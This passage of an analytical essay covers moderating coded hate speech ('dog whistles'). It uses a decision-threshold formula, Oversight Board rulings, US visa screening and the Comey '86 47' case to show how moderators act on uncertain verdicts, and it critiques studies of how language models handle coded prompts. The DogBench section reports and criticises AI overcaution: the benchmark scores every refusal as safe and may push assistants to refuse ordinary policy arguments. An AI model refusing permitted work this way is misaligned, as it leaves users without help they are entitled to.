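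People's explanations of their own judgements have a similar weakness. Saul points out that shoppers don't realise how much a sock's position on the table affects whether they choose it. A human reviewer's stated reasons therefore need checking too.

Only the parts of an explanation that someone else can verify are useful. A reviewer can check the claim "The author used this phrase beside a slur in March" by finding the post, and may find that it was a quotation or someone else's words, but has nothing to look up for "The tone suggests hostility."

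## Choosing what to do with an uncertain verdict

Even after careful checking, a reviewer can usually say only how likely it is that a post is coded, and the platform still has to decide what to do. It could do nothing, add an explanation of the term, ask a person to look, show the post to fewer people, remove it, or report the author to the authorities. Some of these actions do far more damage than others when the verdict is wrong, so they require more confidence.

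### How sure to be before acting

Let p be the probability that a post is coded. Let F be the harm that an action does if the post is ordinary, and M the harm that it prevents if the post is coded. Acting is better than doing nothing when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which is the same as:

p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a platform thinks wrongly removing an ordinary post is four times as bad as leaving a coded one up, it should remove a post only when it is more than 80 percent sure the post is coded, since 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8. A detector can't determine the four-to-one ratio, because it is a value judgement.

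A platform's threshold for removing posts applies to each post separately. If a detector's flags are 80 percent correct on average, some flagged posts are almost certainly coded and others are only about as likely as not to be. A platform that removed them all would remove many that fall below its threshold. When coded posts are rare, the average is usually far below 80 percent.

| Action | Harm if the post is ordinary | Confidence needed |
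|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | None | None |
| Explain the term beside the post | Small, if the note doesn't accuse the author | Low |
| Send it to a human reviewer | Some of the reviewer's time | Low |
| Reduce its reach | The author loses readers, often without knowing why | Fairly high |
| Remove it | The author loses the post, and perhaps later the account | High |
| Report the author to an authority | Possible investigation, deportation or prosecution | Usually very high |

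An author who doesn't know that a post's reach has been reduced can't challenge the decision, so a mistake may never be discovered. That is a good reason to set the threshold for reducing reach closer to the one for removal than the apparent mildness of the penalty suggests.

Human review only postpones the decision. It is most useful when the probability is near the removal threshold, where a second look is most likely to change the outcome. It achieves little if the reviewer is no better than the software at interpreting the coded language.

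Reporting someone doesn't always require near-certainty. If the coded message might be a plan to kill someone, M is enormous, so the formula allows a report on much weaker evidence. Police can reasonably ask questions on a modest suspicion. But the harm to an innocent person grows with each later step, from a search to an arrest to a trial, so the confidence required should grow too.

### Rules about intent, effect and use

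The platform's rule determines what p in the formula is the probability of. Under a rule about intent, p is the probability that the author meant the covert message. Such a rule fits most people's idea of fairness, but applying it requires evidence about the author that a moderator seldom has.

Under a rule about effect, moderators judge a post by how readers will take it. In 2022 the Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review moderation on Facebook and Instagram, recommended a rule close to this. It wanted Meta to explain that its policy prohibits even implicit references to protected groups when the reference "would reasonably be understood". Moderators can apply this without knowing what the poster intended, but they have to decide whose understanding counts. Most people don't understand a good dog whistle, so a test based on the typical reader would let it through. A test based on the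 in-group would catch it, but would also catch people who repeat the phrase innocently.

The word "Zionist" names a supporter of a political movement, but some people use it to mean Jews or Israelis. Meta chose a rule that covers only certain uses of the word. In July 2024 it announced that it would remove attacks on "Zionists" that weren't explicitly about the movement and that used antisemitic stereotypes or threatened harm. Its examples included claims that Zionists run the world or control the media, comparisons with vermin, and calls for physical harm. A post calling Zionism unjust could stay up.

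Reviewers can apply most of Meta's 2024 rule on the word "Zionist" by reading the sentence, and users can tell in advance what it forbids. The rule does little about deniable language, though. It covers overt claims such as "Zionists control the media", but someone who uses the word to mean Jews in a polite sentence may avoid everything on its list. The risk of wrongful removal falls mainly on pro-Palestinian users, who in the United States are mostly on the left, although antisemites on the far right use the word too. Meta replaced its hate speech policy with a "Hateful Conduct" policy in January 2025, so the 2024 wording may no longer be current.

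The Board considered a similar problem in September 2024, when it ruled that three Facebook posts containing "From the river to the sea" could stay up. According to Axios' *Meta oversight board rules pro-Palestinian phrase not hate speech violation* (2024), the Board found signs of solidarity with Palestinians in the posts but no call for violence or exclusion, and no mention of Hamas. The Irish Times' *Meta’s Oversight Board says ‘from the river to the sea’ posts* (2024) quotes the Board's view that the phrase has several meanings and that "context is crucial".

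A minority of the Board wanted Meta to presume that the phrase glorified Hamas unless the post clearly showed otherwise. Both sides accepted that the phrase was ambiguous, but they disagreed about what to do with a post that contains the slogan and no other evidence. That decision depends on whether a false alarm or a miss is worse. Under the majority's approach, pro-Palestinian users are less likely to lose innocent posts, but Jewish users are more likely to see the slogan from people who mean it as a threat.

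### Two racist posts that stayed up

A more recent decision, the Oversight Board's *Emojis Targeting Black People* (February 2026), concerns two posts from May 2025 that Meta should have removed but didn't.

The Brazilian post was a film clip of two men arguing over who owns a monkey. Someone had labelled the men "Barcelona" and "Real Madrid", added text about boys rising to prominence in Brazilian football, and captioned the clip with a monkey emoji. The other was a comment on an Irish video condemning racist abuse of a Black woman in the street. The commenter looked forward to "glorious fun" outside with "all the" monkeys, again using the emoji.

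Meta's software flagged the clip and the Irish comment as possible violations but took no action. It classified the clip as harmless and couldn't confidently tell that the comment was in English. Twelve people reported the clip and 62 reported the comment. After appeals, human reviewers left both up. Meta removed them only when the Board took the cases.

The Board found that removal was proportionate and that a label or warning screen would not have been enough. For more ambiguous posts, it encourages Meta to try milder measures, such as giving the author a chance to reconsider, which is much the same ranking as in the table above. The Board also looked at the 150 most popular public posts with the monkey emoji on each platform. Most involved videos of monkeys, memes or pranks, and some people who appeared to be Black used the emoji about themselves as a joke. Banning it would have removed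 mostly harmless posts.

Meta's current system might not have done better. In most countries, it now removes hateful content only after a user or trusted partner organisation reports it, rather than on automatic detection alone. Language models recheck posts, mainly those already flagged for removal. This should prevent some false alarms, but rechecking flagged posts can't catch a post that the first system wrongly cleared, as happened in both cases.

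Relying on reports also means that errors can depend on who does the reporting. Outsiders won't report a code they don't recognise, and an organised group can report its opponents in bulk. Meta could judge reported posts consistently and still act more often against the side whose opponents report more. The two emoji cases don't divide neatly by party, since Meta's errors harmed Black users and footballers.

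### Screening visa holders

People can lose their home or liberty when a government acts on a mistaken verdict, while a platform's mistake usually only gets a post removed. In March 2025, news reports described a US State Department programme called "Catch and Revoke", which would use AI to help review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders. Officials were looking for people who appeared to support Hamas or other designated terrorist groups, so the risk fell mainly on pro-Palestinian students, and therefore mostly on the left.

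The reports gave no error rates, and even a very low one would be worrying. A person's account contains many posts, and a single false alarm might be enough to bring the owner under suspicion. If a detector wrongly flags one ordinary post in 1,000, and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one of a student's 200 innocent posts is:

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18 percent

Among 10,000 students who support no terrorist group, about 1,800 would have a flagged post. Officials who read each post in context could clear many of these students, but they would still need a rule for ambiguous slogans. An official who agreed with the Oversight Board's minority could treat "From the river to the sea" on its own as grounds for revoking a visa.

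### The "86 47" case

In May 2025 James Comey, a former FBI director and prominent critic of Donald Trump, posted a photograph of seashells arranged to form "86 47", with the caption "Cool shell formation on my beach walk". In American slang, to "86" something is to get rid of it, and Trump is the 47th president. After an 11-month investigation, a grand jury indicted Comey on two felony charges (Roberts, *Comey Tries to 86 the Seashells Case*, 2026). The charges are threatening the president and transmitting a threat across state lines (Raw Story, *Judge punts James Comey trial to 2027 with 'true threat' challenge*, 2026).

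Comey soon took the post down. ABC News' *Attorneys for James Comey return to court to fight DOJ's efforts* (2026) quotes his explanation that he "didn't realize some folks associate those numbers with violence". JC Post's *Former FBI Director explains “86 47" seashells post* (2026) reports his lawyers' arguments that he was publishing someone else's political statement and that the slogan appears at protests and on thousands of items sold online.

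Prosecutors replied in August 2026 that there was "no serious dispute" that people could understand the post as a threat (Tucker, 2026, *'No serious dispute' that Comey's seashell post could be read*). They also questioned whether Comey had found the shells already arranged. Jewish World Review reports that they pointed to recent attempts to assassinate Trump and cited Merriam-Webster and Wikipedia to show how common "86" is.

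That may not be enough under the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling in *Counterman v. Colorado*. Billy Counterman had sent hundreds of unwelcome Facebook messages to a musician he had never met, and Colorado convicted him without having to prove that he knew how threatening they were. The Court held that the First Amendment requires the government to prove at least recklessness, meaning that the speaker consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would view the words as threatening violence. A statute can require more than recklessness.

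The prosecution has to show that the post was a threat and that Comey was aware of the risk that people would read it as one. The fact that people *could* read it that way is weak evidence that it was a threat, since almost any code can be read in more than one way, and it doesn't show that Comey was aware of the risk. The dictionary evidence is weak too. If "86" is common slang, Comey probably knew that it meant "get rid of", but voters get rid of politicians without violence. The merchandise helps the defence more, because a slogan that thousands of people use to express opposition is poor evidence that any one of them wants the president dead.

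The assassination attempts are a better reason for the Secret Service to have asked Comey about the post than for a court to convict him. They increase the harm that could come from ignoring a real threat, but they are little evidence of whether he knew his post would look like one.

In 2022, when Joe Biden was the 46th president, the right-wing activist Jack Posobiec posted "86 46", an unusually close comparison from the other side. Mediaite reported that a CBS interviewer told Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, that the Biden administration never prosecuted Posobiec and that he didn't take the post down. The Post Millennial, a conservative outlet, says Posobiec was calling for Biden's removal under the 25th Amendment. That innocent reading is believable, and Comey's post can be read the same way.

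Blanche answered that grand juries don't look at an image in isolation. SAN's *Todd Blanche says DOJ indictment of Comey is about more than just* reports that he claimed to have further evidence but didn't disclose it. Such evidence could justify treating the two men differently. Based on the posts alone, a consistent rule would prosecute both or neither, but only the critic of the sitting president has faced charges.

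The case was still unresolved at the end of October 2026. In September, the judge had moved Comey's arraignment to January 2027 without ruling on his motions to dismiss the charges for lack of a true threat and for selective prosecution.

### When a chat assistant answers a coded prompt

The decision is different for chat assistants, because they write text as well as judge it. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested ten language models in *Can LLMs Hear the Dogwhistle?* Their benchmark, DogBench, inserts dog whistles from the Mendelsohn glossary into 50 prompt templates, including requests for arguments for or against the term and requests for jokes or stories. They also filled the same templates with openly offensive terms.

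On average, the models gave responses judged harmful to 16.7 percent of the prompts with dog whistles and 3.8 percent of those with explicit terms. The dog whistle rate ranged from 11.8 percent for Microsoft's Phi-4 to 24.6 percent for Mixtral. The two closed models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had rates of 15.2 and 18.4 percent. Liu and colleagues conclude that safety training has taught models to react to offensive words but left them vulnerable to coded ones.

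That is plausible, but the comparison has a serious flaw. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged the responses. For dog whistles only, the researchers gave it the covert meaning and told it to count a response as harmful if, read with that meaning, it defended or normalised hostility. These dog whistles include "school choice", "cut taxes", "property rights" and "religious freedom". A model could write an ordinary essay in favour of school choice and have it scored as harmful because of a meaning that neither the prompt nor the essay mentioned.

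The judge rated 16.45 percent of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to dog whistle prompts as implicitly harmful and 0.33 percent as explicitly harmful. About 98 percent of the model's failures therefore contained no open hostility, so its failure rate depends almost entirely on how implicit verdicts are counted. Across all the models, the judge rated 21.3 percent of responses as harmful when the prompt asked for support of a dog whistle and 13.5 percent when it asked for opposition. The difference could mean that the models endorsed bigotry or that the judge misclassified ordinary advocacy as bigotry.

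People who checked 500 of the scores agreed with 92.6 percent of them. If they used the same criteria as the judge, their agreement shows that the judge applied the criteria consistently, but not that the criteria were right.

Some of the failures are surely real, because the list also includes "Kalergi Plan", the name of a conspiracy theory about replacing white Europeans, and "Zionist Occupation Government". Hardly anyone supports either in an innocent sense, and a model that writes promotional material for them has made a bad mistake. Separate results for each term would distinguish these cases from "school choice", but Liu and colleagues report results only by model, type of prompt and stance.

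The number of terms tested is also unclear. DogBench has 11,150 dog whistle prompts, with 223 terms in each of 50 templates. But the published percentages are consistent with about 36 responses per template, or roughly 1,800 per model. If the researchers did test only a sample, the results depend on how many policy phrases happened to be in it.

A response should count as harmful because of a term's covert meaning only if something besides the term supports that reading, or if the term has almost no ordinary use. An extremist could still word a request innocently and get polished, deniable text, such as a generic essay on school choice. But the same essay would serve anyone who supports school choice, and under the threshold formula, a small chance of helping an extremist write it doesn't justify refusing all of them.

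DogBench can't detect wrongful refusals because it counts every refusal as safe. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Llama 3.1 8B refused about 24 percent of the dog whistle prompts, but the results don't show how many of those refusals involved ordinary policies. The glossary draws heavily on the American right, so training an assistant to do well on DogBench might make it more reluctant to argue for conservative policies than for liberal ones. Scoring each response twice, with and without the covert meaning in the judge's instructions, would show how much of the fourfold gap comes from those instructions. Adding innocent requests from both political sides would show how many more wrongful refusals come with a lower score.

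### Does it help to tell a model to give the benefit of the doubt?

Operators can also tell a model what to do when it isn't sure. The Blue Square Alliance Against Hate, a group that campaigns against antisemitism, did this in *Testing Next-Generation AI to Better Detect Antisemitism*. It prompted models to classify a post as "Not Antisemitic" if the language was "genuinely ambiguous" and could reasonably be read either way.

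The group tested the prompt on about 450 posts from its own benchmark. Its annotators had labelled 37 percent of them antisemitic. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with extra reasoning, had a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.88. That works out to about 20 missed posts among the 167 antisemitic ones and about 14 wrongly flagged among the 283 others, a false positive rate of 5 percent.

Those scores are good, but they are for the whole prompt, which also contained detailed rules about coded language and Israel. The group didn't report a run without the benefit-of-the-doubt instruction, so nobody can tell whether it helped. Older systems scored lower in other studies, but those studies used different models and posts, so the comparison doesn't show the instruction's effect either. The group also left out replies and posts that depended on obscure events, which removed many of the most uncertain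 cases.

A model that followed the instruction literally would clear every successful dog whistle, because speakers design deniable language to have an innocent reading. In practice the model has to apply some threshold for how much ambiguity is "genuine", but nobody has stated what it is. A number, such as the 80 percent in the earlier example, would at least let an auditor check whether the model met it.

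The model may also give one side more benefit of the doubt than the other. Blue Square's prompt distinguishes criticism of Israeli policy from rhetoric that denies Jewish self-determination, and many anti-Zionists would dispute where that line falls. A model could treat every phrase it classifies as ambiguous leniently and still treat one side more harshly, because it classifies fewer of that side's phrases as ambiguous. A proper test would run the same left-wing and right-wing posts with and without the instruction, then compare how false alarms and misses change for each side.

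### Stating both readings, abstaining and appealing

A model can give more than one reading of a post. If asked about a post that mentions "globalists", it could give both the ordinary and the antisemitic meaning, and add that nothing in the post shows which the author meant. This suits an assistant helping someone understand a post, and it gives a human reviewer both readings to check.

Presenting two readings side by side could also mislead, because they look equally likely even if one accounts for 99 percent of uses. An assistant that mentioned antisemitism whenever someone wrote "bankers" would spread suspicion of innocent people. The assistant should say which reading is more common and what evidence would favour the other. Neither DogBench nor the detection studies measured whether such answers improve people's judgements.

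Kruk and colleagues threw out GPT-4's verdicts when they changed between runs, in effect letting the model abstain. This raised precision but lowered recall. It was only a partial test of abstention, because they were building a dataset, where discarding difficult texts does little harm. On a platform, someone has to deal with the texts the model leaves undecided. If a model abstains more often on one political side's posts, people will judge a larger share of that side's posts than of the other's, so an audit should report abstentions as well as errors for each side.

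Appeals let people correct mistakes that the software can't recognise, but they depend on the author learning of the decision and the second reviewer knowing more than the first. In the emoji cases, the reviewers who heard the appeals repeated the original error. The Board picked these two cases for their importance, so they can't show how often this happens. The share of appeals that succeed wouldn't show it either, because people choose whether to appeal, and someone wrongly accused of using a code they have never heard of may give up.

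Meta also sometimes warns Instagram users that it has flagged their comment and lets them delete it. That could work well for coded language, since someone who repeated a phrase innocently can withdraw it without a penalty. But Meta couldn't tell the Board whether the Irish commenter had received such a warning, because it keeps the relevant data for only 30 days. Meta would need to keep this data longer to find out whether warned users delete the comment, reword it or switch to a new code.
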